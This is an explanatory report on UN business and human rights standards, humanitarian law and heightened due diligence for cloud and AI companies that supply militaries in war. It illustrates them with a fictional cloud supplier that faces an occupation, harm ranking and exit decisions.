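# UN business and human rights standards and technology companies in armed conflict

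## The UN texts and their relation to the laws of war

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are 31 principles about the harm that business does to people. They cover what states should do to prevent it, what companies should do of their own accord, and how victims should get redress, and they apply to every company in every sector. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, the expert body that promotes and interprets the principles, applied them to war in a 2020 report, *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions*, and in a 2022 guide for companies written with the UN Development Programme (UNDP). People who argue that a seller of AI or cloud services has its own responsibilities in a customer's war cite these three texts.

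Suppose an army stores its intelligence on a company's servers, or picks targets with the help of the company's AI model, and some of the attacks that follow are unlawful. The UN expects the company to have looked for that risk before signing the contract and to have kept looking afterwards. If the company finds that it is contributing to the harm, it should stop. If its product is directly linked to the harm but the company has not contributed, it should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the army's conduct. If it has no leverage and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship. These expectations apply even if the sale was legal in the company's home country. They are not binding law in themselves, and lawyers disagree about whether the law of war adds binding duties.

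### A responsibility, not a treaty obligation

An earlier UN draft, the Norms on Transnational Corporations and Other Business Enterprises, would have gone much further by making international law bind companies directly, with human rights duties as broad as those that states accept by treaty. The draft set business against human rights groups and won little support from governments, Ruggie (2011) recalls in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, the report that presented the final text to the UN Human Rights Council. The Council's predecessor declined to act on the draft. In 2005 it instead created the post of Special Representative of the Secretary-General, which John Ruggie held for six years.

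Ruggie's framework has three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies, through policy, regulation and courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means acting with due diligence to avoid infringing them and dealing with the harm they are involved in. Victims need better access to effective remedy, in or out of court. The Council welcomed the framework in 2008 and endorsed the Guiding Principles, which put it into practice, on 16 June 2011. UNDP's *Business and human rights in conflict* (2022) records that the endorsement was unanimous.

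The Guiding Principles use "duty" for states and "responsibility" for companies to mark a legal difference. A state's duty comes from the treaties it has joined. The official commentary describes the corporate responsibility as "a global standard of expected conduct". This responsibility applies whether or not the local government meets its own obligations, and it can require more than national law does. However, the general principles at the start of the text state that nothing in it should be read as creating new obligations under international law, and the commentary leaves liability and enforcement largely to national law. Davis makes a similar point about states in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, writing that the Guiding Principles spell out what states' existing duties imply and were never meant to add to them.

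Lawyers call a standard of this kind soft law, meaning that it carries authority but is not itself legally binding. It can gain force when other institutions adopt it. Davis describes how the International Finance Corporation included the responsibility to respect human rights in its performance standards, and how it passed from those standards into the rules of export credit agencies and of the private banks that follow the Equator Principles. What the UN says a company should do may then become a condition of a loan.

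### Four provisions

Principle 7 is the only one devoted to conflict-affected areas, which are places with armed conflict, occupation or widespread violence, and it is addressed to states. Because the risk of gross human rights abuses is higher in these areas, states should help ensure that companies are not involved in them. They should engage with companies early, help them assess the risk, deny public support to any company that is involved in gross abuses and refuses to cooperate, and check that their own laws deal with the risk. According to the commentary, the "home" state of a multinational has to help because the "host" state may have lost control of its territory.

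That picture fits a foreign mine in a civil war better than a contract to supply an army with cloud services. The Working Group lists the conflicts that had drawn attention to business at the time of drafting, including those in Colombia, Liberia, Sierra Leone and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When the customer is an army, the state that ought to protect people from the company may be using the company's product against them, and it may also be the company's home state. Principle 6 partly addresses this problem. Under it, states should promote respect for human rights by the companies they buy from, including through the terms of contracts. But a defence ministry that writes such terms is partly restricting its own conduct.

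One sentence in the commentary to principle 12 links the UN principles to the law of war. Principle 12 sets the minimum list of rights that companies should respect: those in the International Bill of Human Rights and in the International Labour Organization's declaration on fundamental rights at work. The commentary adds that circumstances may call for further standards, and recommends that in armed conflict companies "should respect the standards of international humanitarian law", the law that governs conduct in war.

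Principle 17 defines human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company assesses actual and potential harm to people, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the response works and tells the public about it. Several details matter to a supplier of technology:

- The process covers harm with a direct link to a company's products through its business relationships. The commentary to principle 13 counts state bodies among those relationships, so an army that buys the product is one.
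- It should start as early as possible, since the drafting of a contract can already raise or lower the risk.
- The risk in question is the risk to people. A review of the danger to the company's own finances does not meet the standard.
- A company with too many customers to examine them all should find where the risk is greatest, and one of the things to look at is the setting in which a client operates.

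Under Principle 23, a company that might cause gross human rights abuses, or contribute to them, should handle that risk "as a legal compliance issue", whichever country it is working in. In practice, this makes the risk a matter for a company's lawyers rather than its sustainability team. The commentary gives the example of complicity with security forces in conflict-affected areas. It also cites cross-border civil claims and countries that have written the crimes of the International Criminal Court into laws that cover companies. Principle 23 does not cover companies that are only directly linked to the harm, so its application to a supplier depends on whether the supplier contributed to the army's abuses.

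### From rising risk to heightened due diligence

The Guiding Principles do not call for a special kind of due diligence in war. By 2020, the number of civil wars had almost tripled since the Principles were endorsed, according to the Working Group's figures. One of the most common questions companies and states asked the Working Group was when ordinary due diligence stopped being enough. The Working Group presented its answer to the UN General Assembly that year, after consulting states, companies and civil society in several regions.

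The Working Group makes its central argument in paragraph 13. It concedes that the Guiding Principles mention no different type of due diligence for conflict, but notes that they rest on proportionality, meaning "the higher the risk, the more complex the processes." According to Principle 7, the risk of gross abuses is higher in conflict-affected areas. The Working Group concludes that companies should heighten their due diligence there and that states should heighten their own action.

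The argument is sound but limited. Principle 17 makes the complexity of due diligence vary with the risk of severe harm and with the context. Principle 7 is addressed to states, but the Working Group borrows only its statement about risk, and conflict is no less dangerous when a company assesses it. This supports wider and more frequent due diligence of the same kind, but it does not show that a company must study the conflict itself.

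The Working Group needed a further argument for that, which it gives in paragraphs 42 to 44. It argues that a company can respect everybody's rights and still make a war worse. Guards who behave perfectly may escalate local violence by being there. Hiring that meets every human rights standard may look like favour to one group. A simple land purchase may build on an earlier eviction. The Working Group concludes that companies are not neutral in a conflict, whatever they intend, and should examine their effect on the conflict as well as on rights. This is a claim about how business and conflict interact, and it is not based much on the 2011 wording. One could accept paragraph 13 and still doubt this claim, or doubt that lessons about land and hiring apply to software. The doubt seems weak when the customer is a military, since the product goes to one side of the war.

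The Working Group discussed technology only briefly, near the end of the report. Citing the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on the use of AI in current conflicts, it wrote that companies which develop or trade "such means of warfare" should follow the Guiding Principles. General-purpose cloud storage may not be a means of warfare, but the Guiding Principles still apply to companies that provide it, because they cover all business. The Working Group also rejected any special treatment for the technology sector. It saw no fundamental difference in outcome between a mining company whose trucks a militia uses for attacks and a social platform on which extremists incite the same attacks. It left largely open what the standards concretely require of technology companies. "Much work remains to be done", it wrote, and it proposed an initiative of industry, states and civil society,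 perhaps modelled on the code of conduct for private security firms. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, later took a step in that direction with its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), which is also voluntary.

The 2022 guide mainly added a method rather than new obligations. UNDP explains that crises in Myanmar, Ukraine and elsewhere had brought companies under closer scrutiny, and that companies were asking how to follow the 2020 recommendation in practice. The guide, written for managers, combines human rights due diligence with conflict analysis and covers when heightened due diligence applies and how to carry it out. UNDP's *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (2022), an introduction to the guide, describes a shift in focus from how conflict affects a company's operations to how those operations affect people and the conflict.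 *Heightened Human Rights Due Diligence* (Miller, Cechvala and Kaye, 2025), a UNDP manual for trainers that builds on the guide, applies the process to companies that operate in a conflict-affected or high-risk area and to those that only have value chains there. The process can therefore apply to a cloud provider with no office in the war zone.

### Does humanitarian law bind a company?

Under the commentary to principle 12, companies are expected to respect humanitarian law. In paragraph 10 of its 2020 report, the Working Group made the stronger claim that humanitarian law "binds State and non-State actors, including businesses", as well as managers and staff, where their activities have a close link to an armed conflict. Direct military, logistical or financial support to a party can create that link. The support need not take place near the fighting, and the company need not have intended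 to help either side. Under this test, a company that runs an army's servers from another continent would very probably be bound.

The more common starting point is that humanitarian law places its duties on the parties to a conflict, meaning states and organised armed groups. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war*, an analysis of attacks on data centres, treats states as the primary subjects of this law, as does the ICRC's 2024 report on contemporary conflicts. The Lieber Institute's *The Role of the Private Sector in Ensuring Respect for IHL* (2024) points out that the ICRC report mentions the private sector but describes states as "primarily responsible" for compliance. If that is right, the law applies to a company mainly through its people, when one of them commits a war crime or assists in one. Under the usual international test, given in the commentary to principle 17, assistance means knowingly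 providing practical help that has a substantial effect on the crime. This test is much harder to meet than the one in paragraph 10, because it requires a crime and knowledge, while paragraph 10 requires only support for a party at war.

Some lawyers take a middle position. The article *Environmental obligations of business entities during armed conflicts* accepts that humanitarian law does not address business directly, but argues that companies still have environmental duties in wartime, derived from humanitarian law and other sources of international law.

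The ICRC's position also falls between the two. *What private businesses need to know about international humanitarian law* (2024), which the ICRC wrote with the Australian and French Red Cross societies, says that the law "directly binds all individuals" whose activities have a sufficient connection to a conflict. These can include a company's staff, depending on what they do, so the law can apply directly to the company's operations. Both the company and its staff can face legal risk, for complicity as well as for their own acts, but this risk arises mostly under national law. The ICRC's position differs slightly in wording from paragraph 10, in which the Working Group says the law binds businesses as well as individuals.

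The Working Group's account of a "close link" cites a 2020 publication by the Australian Red Cross and RMIT University, apparently the local version of a 2006 ICRC brochure, *Business and international humanitarian law*. The ICRC replaced that brochure in November 2024 with *Private Businesses and Armed Conflict*. The older subtitle described an introduction to the "rights and obligations of business enterprises", and the new one refers to "relevant rules", though a change of subtitle is weak evidence on its own. Anyone who quotes paragraph 10 as the Red Cross view is nevertheless relying on a summary of guidance that the ICRC has since revised.

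AI has made the question more pressing. In *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, October 2026), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo treat as unsettled "when, if ever" an industry actor can be held accountable for violations. They expect suppliers to become more entangled in conflicts than arms makers traditionally were, because many AI products need monitoring, updates and refinement while the military is using them. Forces without the technical knowledge to run a system alone will also rely on the supplier's advice. An engineer who adjusts a targeting tool during a campaign comes closer to meeting either the "close link" or the "sufficient connection" test than a manufacturer that shipped rifles the year before.

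A close connection to the conflict can also expose the company to attack. Humanitarian law protects civilian staff and property, but the ICRC warns that a company can lose this protection through its own decisions. Bruun and Bo cite Iran's strikes in 2026 on Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Whether a data centre is a lawful target is a separate question from whether its owner has duties.

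Whether humanitarian law binds companies directly makes little difference to what a company ought to do, since the Guiding Principles already ask it to respect that law. The difference matters when something has gone wrong. If the law binds the company itself, its conduct can be unlawful even where no legislature has made it so, and a claimant need not first prove that a manager was guilty. The company itself is liable only where national law provides for it if humanitarian law binds only the warring parties and individuals. The Working Group notes elsewhere in the report that some companies escape criminal liability simply because corporate criminal responsibility does not exist. But national courts will mostly have to enforce the law on either reading, so the practical difference is smaller than it appears.

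The stronger reading also makes it hard to say what the law would require of a company. Humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate to the expected military advantage. A commander can make that judgement, but a cloud provider usually knows neither the expected harm nor the expected advantage. To bind the provider, the rule would have to require something the provider can do, such as refusing a tool to an army that it knows is ignoring the rule. That duty would look a lot like the existing ban on assisting a crime. The Working Group may also have found the law unclear, since it suggested that states consider an international agreement to clarify prohibited activities and forms of liability for business in conflict.

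In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) support considering humanitarian law when military AI is designed, but warn that states may come to rely too much on industry to make the technology lawful. They call for realistic expectations and clear legal responsibilities.

### The UN reports on AI of 2025 and 2026

The Working Group returned to AI in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), which applies the Guiding Principles to states and companies that buy and use AI systems without developing them. The report does not directly cover development, though the Working Group notes that the responsibility to respect human rights applies throughout a system's life cycle. None of the report's four stated objectives concerns armed conflict, but a defence ministry is a state buyer, so its purchases seem to fall within the report's scope. In its review of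 existing law, the Working Group criticises the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty in the field, for exempting national security and defence. It says the exemption weakens accountability where the risks are high.

The UN human rights office dealt with military use more openly in its report of 18 June 2026 on human rights and digital technologies. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre, in *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, summarises the report as a study of what states owe under human rights law at each stage of an AI system's life. The office lists the military among the fields where automated decisions amplify bias and make errors harder to detect. It recommends that states refrain from deploying AI, or prohibit it, in high-risk settings, including military applications, where they cannot effectively reduce the risks. For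 military use, it asks for restraint from the states that deploy AI systems, not from the companies that sell them. For companies, it recommends that states use a mix of regulation and incentives in line with the Guiding Principles.

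## How heightened due diligence is carried out

In heightened due diligence, a company examines how its business might affect the conflict as well as whom it might harm. Miller and colleagues, whose UNDP training manual sets out the process step by step, say this involves more than doing "more and better" human rights work. They consider a company to affect a conflict if anything it does or fails to do shapes the conflict's nature or intensity, even if the company had no part in starting it.

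The Working Group bases heightened due diligence on its claim, in paragraph 43 of the 2020 report, that businesses "are not neutral actors". The mere presence of a company's security guards can escalate violence even if they behave well, and an ordinary review that looks only for abuses would miss this. Graf and Iff add in *Respecting Human Rights in Conflict Regions* that once a business becomes involved in a conflict, its human rights risks escalate and become largely unpredictable. A company concerned only with human rights therefore still has reason to consider its effects on the conflict.

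The Working Group still wants companies to try to be impartial by staying independent of both sides and avoiding anything that looks like support for either. A mining company or a bank can attempt this, but a company that sells cloud services to one of the armies cannot, because it is helping that side, and its analysis has to start from that fact.

### What triggers it

The Working Group drew on a UN framework of risk factors for atrocity crimes. Its triggers fall into four groups:

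- armed conflict or other serious instability, such as an irregular change of regime, a war in a neighbouring country or mass unemployment
- weak or absent state structures, for example courts that lack independence or security forces that civilians do not control
- a record of serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law
- warning signs, including stockpiles of weapons, emergency laws, hate speech, militias, a state that mobilises against a particular group, and the expulsion of aid groups or media

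The 2022 guide's list of twelve signs repeats most of these and adds some that concern daily life, such as the presence of displaced people or a climate of fear that keeps people from meeting their basic needs. It also covers widespread violence that falls below the legal threshold of armed conflict. Miller and colleagues offer a similar checklist of 18 questions. Any "yes" suggests that heightened due diligence is warranted, unless the company's activities and its "value and/or user chains" are very limited. They advise companies to carry it out when in doubt.

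These lists suit a company deciding whether to open a mine or an office in a fragile state. Users of the checklist pick a location where their company operates and answer the questions for that place. A cloud company with its offices and data centres in a stable democracy could truthfully answer "no" to nearly every question, even if an army renting its servers is fighting abroad.

Other wording in the same texts is broader. In its passage on exit, the Working Group refers to activities "in or linked to a conflict-affected context". Miller and colleagues mention companies that provide products or services to such areas, as well as those with value chains there, and they want companies to map their individual users as well as their suppliers. On this wording, the test is where the army uses the product. The army is the user and is in the war, even if the company argues that its user chain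 ends at a ministry in a peaceful capital. The Guiding Principles also tie responsibility to business relationships, wherever the company is based. The broader reading is therefore the better one, although neither list of triggers states it explicitly.

The triggers are also too broad. Read literally, the sign about displaced people covers any peaceful country that takes in refugees. A cloud company with customers in a hundred countries would find a trigger in many of them and still not know which to examine first.

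*Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for ICT Companies* (Easterday, 2022) deals with both problems better. This toolkit comes from the non-profit JustPeace Labs and the consultancy BSR, with funding from Google and Meta. One of its triggers is the release of a product that parties to a conflict, including a government, are likely to use or misuse in ways that heighten the conflict, wherever the company is. Easterday also advises companies to give market share less weight when the possible harm is grave, and to give a lot of weight to signs of atrocities or serious loss of life. The people at risk may be a whole population and not just the company's users, which matters for military contracts because the people under attack are usually not the supplier's customers.

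Most of the toolkit's examples concern social media, government requests for data and staff safety. BSR's *Conflict-Sensitive Human Rights Due Diligence for Tech Companies*, a summary of the toolkit by Easterday and Ayesha Khan, lists guidance for particular technologies, including AI, as work still to be done.

### The eight steps, with an invented company

Tarnfield is a fictional cloud company in a stable country. In peacetime it sells its country's defence ministry storage and an AI tool that translates and searches documents. The contract also covers the ministry's hospitals, which treat civilians as well as soldiers. Two years later the country's army occupies a border region of a neighbouring country. Intelligence units begin to load intercepted phone calls onto Tarnfield's servers, and the ministry connects the occupied region's civilian hospitals to the same system.

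The first step is a conflict analysis, which examines what drives the conflict, who takes part, and how the drivers and participants interact. Miller and colleagues divide the drivers into structural (such as regional inequality), behavioural (such as repeated violence by security forces) and attitudinal (such as the belief that another group is a threat). The analysis should help a company anticipate what could trigger more violence and how the conflict might unfold. The Working Group also wants companies to study each actor's motives and capacity for violence.

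Tarnfield's customer is one of those actors. An analysis that covers the militias across the border but treats the ministry only as a client will miss what Tarnfield most needs to know: the army's record in earlier wars, how it chooses targets and what it wants from the occupied region. Tarnfield could have learned much of this from public sources before it signed.

The analysis should also draw on the views of the people affected. The Working Group stresses that a company needs to know both the facts and how different groups see the situation. People in the occupied region have good reason to distrust a supplier of the occupying army, and talking to it could put them in danger. Easterday recommends working through third parties, with extra security, when a conflict is intense, and that may be the only option here.

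In step 2, the company combines this analysis with a map of its own business to find its actual and possible effects. Tarnfield's map needs separate entries for the defence ministry's payroll office, hospitals and intelligence units, because the risks differ so much between them. Easterday suggests three useful questions: whether only one side uses the product, whether it strengthens that side's position, and whether the army is likely to use it for illegal targeting decisions. Tarnfield can answer the first two immediately. It may not be able to answer the third, because it can see how much data a unit stores but not what the data is or what officers do with it.

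Step 3 is to rank the harms. The ranking rule has changed since 2020 and needs separate treatment below.

In step 4 the company plans how to stop and remedy its own part in a harm, or how to use its leverage if it is only linked to the harm. Tarnfield might switch off the AI search tool for the intelligence units, add limits on use to the contract, or press the ministry to change how it checks targets.

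Step 5 is to test the plan with the people it affects and against the conflict analysis, in case it creates a new harm. If Tarnfield withdraws its translation tool and the intelligence units switch to a worse one, they may misread more calls and attack more of the wrong people. Tarnfield should take that possibility seriously, but any supplier with a profitable contract has a financial reason to believe this argument, so the step only works if someone outside the sales team judges the evidence.

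In step 6 the company builds the response into its contracts, procedures and pay. Miller and colleagues list bonuses among the things to revise. If Tarnfield's sales staff earn more when the ministry uses more storage, they have a reason not to ask why use has tripled since the invasion. Miller and colleagues place final responsibility with the chief executives and the board, and generally advise against creating a new internal structure to handle this.

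This step also includes remedy. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should offer a grievance mechanism, a channel through which people can complain and seek redress. The Working Group considers these channels more important in conflict, but warns that they may not suit allegations of gross abuses. Tarnfield also faces a more basic difficulty, because a family whose house the army has bombed will probably never learn which company's servers held the intelligence. A complaints page does little for them, so Tarnfield would have to look for victims itself, perhaps through investigators or human rights groups in the region.

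Step 7 is to tell the public, and especially the people affected, what the company has done. Miller and colleagues qualify this heavily, because parties to the conflict will read whatever a company publishes, and a detailed report could provoke them or put staff and witnesses at risk. The caution is reasonable, but a company can also use it as an excuse to publish nothing, which a military customer will usually prefer. Tarnfield could at least publish which kinds of service it sells to the ministry, what uses it forbids and whether it has restricted any, without naming a unit or a witness.

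Step 8 is to repeat all of this, which matters most for Tarnfield because it signed its contract in peacetime, when even a careful review might have found little wrong. Miller and colleagues advise companies to update the conflict analysis once the patterns in it begin to change, and to reassess when their own business changes. Both changed when the army crossed the border. Easterday suggests reviewing the ranking of conflict areas every quarter while conflicts are stable and at least monthly when the situation warrants it. In an intense, volatile conflict, the company should have a crisis team that meets daily. A full human rights assessment may be too slow by then, so Easterday recommends assessing in advance how particular products could affect conflicts. Tarnfield could have done this for its search tool before any customer went to war.

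### Which harm comes first

A company that cannot deal with every harm at once needs an order. Suppose Tarnfield finds three:

- The search tool wrongly connects civilians in the occupied region to an armed group, and the army kills some of them.
- Tarnfield hires local people to check translations. It pays and treats them well, but nearly all of them come from one of the region's two communities, and the other community resents it.
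- At home, a contractor that is building a data centre for commercial customers makes labourers work in extreme heat, and several die. This has nothing to do with the war.

Under the Guiding Principles, companies that cannot address every harm at once start with the most severe. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it is to restore them to their earlier situation). In 2020 the Working Group added an issue's effect on the conflict as a further consideration, because an issue can score low on all three and still drive violence. An employee's religion, for example, may matter a great deal where religious divisions fuel the war, even if it hardly matters in most places.

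In paragraph 51, the Working Group sets out the order in which to address harms. Harms that are serious for both human rights and the conflict come first, followed by issues that are serious only for the conflict, and then human rights harms that are unlikely to cause or worsen conflict. It says this is because the impact of conflict "is usually more severe for more people."

UNDP published a revised training manual in April 2026 to correct the description of this ranking. Miller and colleagues keep the three categories, but now write that they are "not a fixed mitigation queue". A company decides which harms to address first by their scale, scope and irremediability, and considers a harm's potential to drive conflict when it judges these three factors. Conflict issues may still often outrank human rights harms unconnected to conflict, but not automatically.

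| Tarnfield's harm | Order under paragraph 51 (2020) | Order under the revised manual (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Army kills wrongly identified civilians | 1 | 1 |
| One-sided hiring in the occupied region | 2 | 3 |
| Labourers die on a building site at home | 3 | 2 |

Under paragraph 51, Tarnfield would deal with the resentment over hiring before the deaths on the building site. The revised manual puts the deaths ahead of the hiring, because no one can undo a death, while Tarnfield can recruit from the other community next month. The hiring could move up to second place or even first if the conflict analysis showed that the two communities had fought before and that the hiring might restart the killing, since it would then threaten many lives.

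The revision is an improvement. The Working Group's reason for a fixed order usually holds, but it does not justify following that order in cases where the opposite is true. The new approach also fits the Guiding Principles better. However, it leaves more to the company's judgement. An outsider can easily check whether a company followed a fixed order, but will find it harder to dispute the company's view that some tension is mild and reversible. People can also still cite paragraph 51, because a UNDP training manual cannot amend a Working Group report. The disagreement matters less for a military supplier, because unlawful killing with the help of its product comes first under either method.

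### Responsible exit

If none of this works, Tarnfield has to decide whether to leave. The Guiding Principles allow for that, but do not deal directly with withdrawal from a conflict. The Working Group fills the gap in paragraphs 64 and 65 of its 2020 report, on the principle that a company should consider the risks to people of whatever it does, including leaving. Exit has to be more than flying the foreign staff home. The company should plan it in advance, assess the effects with the people who will feel them, and reduce the damage. The Working Group's examples include:

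- reasonable notice to communities, workers, suppliers and other partners
- continued income for staff if the company only suspends its work
- security for staff whom it cannot evacuate
- handover of any ancillary or charitable services to a suitable body, such as a civil society group

Miller and colleagues advise companies to plan the exit at the same time as the start of the activity, if possible. They also advise companies to check whether leaving could make tensions or violence worse, and whether the harm to people from leaving outweighs the benefits.

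Tarnfield should cut off the intelligence units quickly and keep serving the hospitals until they have a replacement, rather than set a single exit date for the whole contract. The hospitals need months of notice to move patient records and test a new system, and a sudden cut-off could kill patients. If the intelligence units got the same notice, they could go on using the search tool while they copied everything to another provider.

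Tarnfield can do this only if the hospitals have separate accounts and the contract allows it to end one service without ending the others. It would have needed to arrange both before signing. The ministry may also refuse to let Tarnfield withdraw. Easterday warns that in exceptional circumstances a government can force a company to give up operational control, especially of a crucial service. Tarnfield is subject to its own government's laws and cannot escape them by closing a foreign office.

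A company that hands over its services has to decide who receives the data. Few civil society groups could run a hospital network's records, though one could take over a company's literacy programme. The likely recipients are another cloud company or the ministry, which is part of the occupying power. Patient files would show the ministry who had come in with gunshot wounds and where they live.

Miller and colleagues include a case study, based on Telenor's exit from Myanmar, of a telecommunications company whose handover went badly. After the 2021 coup, the armed forces ordered the company to activate surveillance technology on a network with millions of users. The company decided to leave and sell its local business. By the end of the deal, a local conglomerate with ties to the armed forces owned 80% of the business and could access users' past call data. Civil society groups complained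 that the company had not consulted them adequately before announcing the sale. The company replied that protecting the data would have broken local law and endangered its employees.

Miller and colleagues say a company that sells its business should assess whether the buyer can respect human rights, and should ask for specific safeguards. Tarnfield should apply the same check to whoever takes over the hospital records. It could also return each hospital's records to that hospital in a format other systems can read, then delete its own copies. That would be safer than a single transfer to the ministry, although it would not protect the records from soldiers who enter a hospital.

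## When a supplier shares responsibility for what an army does

Under the Guiding Principles, whether Tarnfield, the invented cloud company, should press the defence ministry to change, cut off a service or compensate victims depends on how it is involved in the harm. Principle 13 distinguishes three kinds of involvement, and principles 19 and 22 set out what a company should do in each case.

| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do | Remedy for victims |
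|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Its own conduct is enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Expected |
| Contribute | Its conduct helps or encourages someone else to do the harm | Stop contributing, and use leverage to reduce the harm that remains | Expected |
| Directly linked | A customer or partner does harm connected with its product, and the company has not contributed | Use leverage, try to gain more, and consider leaving if that fails | Not expected, though the company may help |

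A supplier rarely causes what an army does. In 2017 advice about banks, OHCHR, the UN human rights office, explained that a company causes harm only when its own conduct would have been enough to produce it. Tarnfield would meet that test if it refused to hire members of a minority, but its conduct alone can't produce an air strike, which officers must order. When the customer is a military, the dispute is nearly always about whether the supplier contributed to the harm or is only directly linked to it.

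If Tarnfield contributed to the unlawful bombing of a family's house, it should help provide a remedy in proportion to its share of the responsibility, such as compensation, an apology or a change that prevents a repetition. The army remains responsible for its own share. If Tarnfield is only directly linked to the bombing, it should try to change the army's conduct, but the Guiding Principles do not require it to provide a remedy.

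In 2017 the Thun Group of banks, whose members included Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS, argued that a bank generally causes or contributes to harm only through its own activities, such as its employment practices. Any harm a client did with a loan would then count only as linked to the bank, which would never be responsible for remedying it. In *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper*, Ruggie (2017) replied that this position had no basis in the Guiding Principles, which he had written.

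### Where contribution begins

Ruggie describes a continuum between contribution and linkage. A company's place on it depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the abuse, whether it knew or should have known, and how well it tried to prevent the harm. He gives the example of a bank that makes a general loan to a private prison company facing allegations of severe abuse. If the bank lends without a thorough investigation and strict conditions, it has contributed to any harm that follows, even though the loan was not for a particular prison. Likewise, a cloud company that sold storage to an army with a known record of atrocities could not defend itself by saying that the storage was general-purpose.

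OHCHR gave more detail in its advice to the campaign group BankTrack. A company can contribute to harm by giving a customer an incentive to cause it, which takes a specific act or decision, not just a business relationship. A company can also contribute by facilitating harm, which means adding to the conditions that make it possible. Selling an ordinary service is not facilitation in itself, but it becomes so if the company knew or should have known of the risk and did nothing to make the customer reduce it.

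This "should have known" standard is lower than the usual test for aiding a crime, which requires actual knowledge. A company can therefore be responsible for providing a remedy under the Guiding Principles without being criminally complicit.

OHCHR wrote its advice for banks, so it applies to cloud and AI companies only by analogy, though a fairly close one. Banks and these companies both sell a general service that customers use for their own purposes. But a cloud company runs its service every day, whereas a bank may have little involvement after paying out a loan, so the cloud company would find it harder to argue that its part ended with the sale.

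B-Tech, OHCHR's project on technology companies, supports the analogy. According to *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2020), a company can cause or contribute to harm when a third party uses its product to do that harm. A company should therefore take reasonable steps in how it designs, promotes, deploys, sells and licenses its products. The companion paper, *Identifying human rights risks related to end-use* (OHCHR B-Tech, 2020), adds that a company should also examine contracts and the actual use of its products for risk.

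OHCHR judges whether a company contributed to harm by the company's conduct. Two companies could sell the same data storage to the same army, with the same deaths afterwards, and only the one that ignored the warnings would have contributed. OHCHR argues that if harm alone were enough, a careful company would share the blame for everything its customers did. This test is fair to suppliers but hard on victims, whose claim to remedy depends on internal checks they cannot see. The company is also the first to judge its own conduct. If it denies that it contributed, OHCHR does not expect it to provide remedy until a court or another binding process requires it to, although it should cooperate with that process in good faith.

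In *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade*, a draft brief for investors, the law professor Tara Van Ho (2026) proposes a somewhat different test. It starts with how much power the company has over the harm and whether it can independently end the harm or its own part in it. In unclear cases, Van Ho also considers how severe and predictable the harm was and what the company did to prevent it. This test could treat a cloud company more harshly than a rifle maker, because the cloud company can switch off its service at any time and the rifle maker cannot recall its rifles. OHCHR treats leverage as a separate question that affects what a company can do about the harm more than how it is involved.

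### Three cases

Suppose Tarnfield checks the army's record, finds little wrong and sells the ministry general-purpose storage. An intelligence unit later uses phone calls stored there to choose targets, and some of the attacks are unlawful. Tarnfield is directly linked to those attacks. OHCHR requires a link between the product and the harm itself, and here the unit used the product to choose targets. If the ministry had used the servers only for payroll, Tarnfield's business relationship with an abusive army would not be enough to link it to the attacks.

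Some experts would put this sale closer to contribution if Tarnfield had skipped the checks and the army had a bad record. Others would answer that storage has so many uses that it adds little to any one attack. OHCHR allows for that argument, since it excludes conduct that has only a trivial or minor effect on the customer. But the size of the effect depends on the army, and Tarnfield's storage made a real difference if the unit could not have kept millions of calls on its own computers.

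Now suppose journalists report that the unit is using Tarnfield's storage to pick out civilians to kill, and Tarnfield does nothing. Its responsibility has changed even though it has sold nothing new. OHCHR says that a company that learns of such an abuse and fails over time to take reasonable steps could eventually be facilitating it. Tarnfield has contributed at least to the attacks that took place after it had time to respond.

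Experts would disagree about how much time that is. OHCHR sets no deadline. Van Ho expects faster change when the harm is more severe, and wants companies to act on any allegation that comes from a credible source and passes a "laugh test", meaning it is not so outrageous that it seems improbable. Many company lawyers would want firmer evidence before cutting off a ministry. But a company can investigate and restrict a service before it has enough evidence to end a contract. When the allegations involve killing, it should start within days.

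They would also disagree about causation. One defence is that Tarnfield's silence may have changed nothing, if the unit could easily have moved its calls to another provider. This defence is weak because OHCHR asks whether the company added to the conditions that made the harm possible, and because it would excuse every supplier in a competitive market.

The case for contribution is strongest when Tarnfield's engineers adapt an AI model to help the army select targets. Bruun and Goussac list supplier choices that affect whether an army can use a system lawfully, including the training data, the level of autonomy and the threshold at which the system classifies something as a target. If the engineers lower that threshold and the system marks more civilians as fighters, their work has made unlawful killings more likely. Tarnfield has still not caused the deaths alone, because the army decides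 whether to deploy the system and act on its output.

Good safeguards could complicate this classification. If Tarnfield tested the model thoroughly and required an officer to check every name, but the officers skipped the check, it could argue under OHCHR's factors that it took reasonable steps and is only linked to the deaths. Van Ho would also count the safeguards in its favour, but would weigh them against the severity and predictability of the harm. Tarnfield's argument would be much weaker if the deaths came from errors it had found in testing. It also cannot easily say, as a bank can, that it sold an ordinary commercial service.

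All three cases require a harm that counts as a violation. Van Ho points out that where human rights law and the law of war conflict, the law of war determines what is a violation. Tarnfield would not owe remedy for a lawful attack on enemy soldiers just because its model helped find them.

### Leverage over a military customer

According to the United Nations commentary to principle 19, a company that lacks leverage should look for ways to gain it, for example by offering incentives or working with others. OHCHR's suggestions for banks apply easily to cloud companies too. Tarnfield could raise the abuse with the ministry's leadership, persuade other suppliers to do the same, or make further services depend on a change. For arms companies, Van Ho suggests training customers, limiting what they can buy based on their record, setting up a channel for reporting misuse, and writing contracts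 that make misuse expensive.

A cloud supplier has an advantage here because the army will keep needing its service. But the ministry may be able to find another supplier, and contracts or laws may prevent Tarnfield from leaving. OHCHR recommends that the contract include a right to end the relationship on human rights grounds. Tarnfield can obtain that right most easily before it signs, while it can still refuse the sale.

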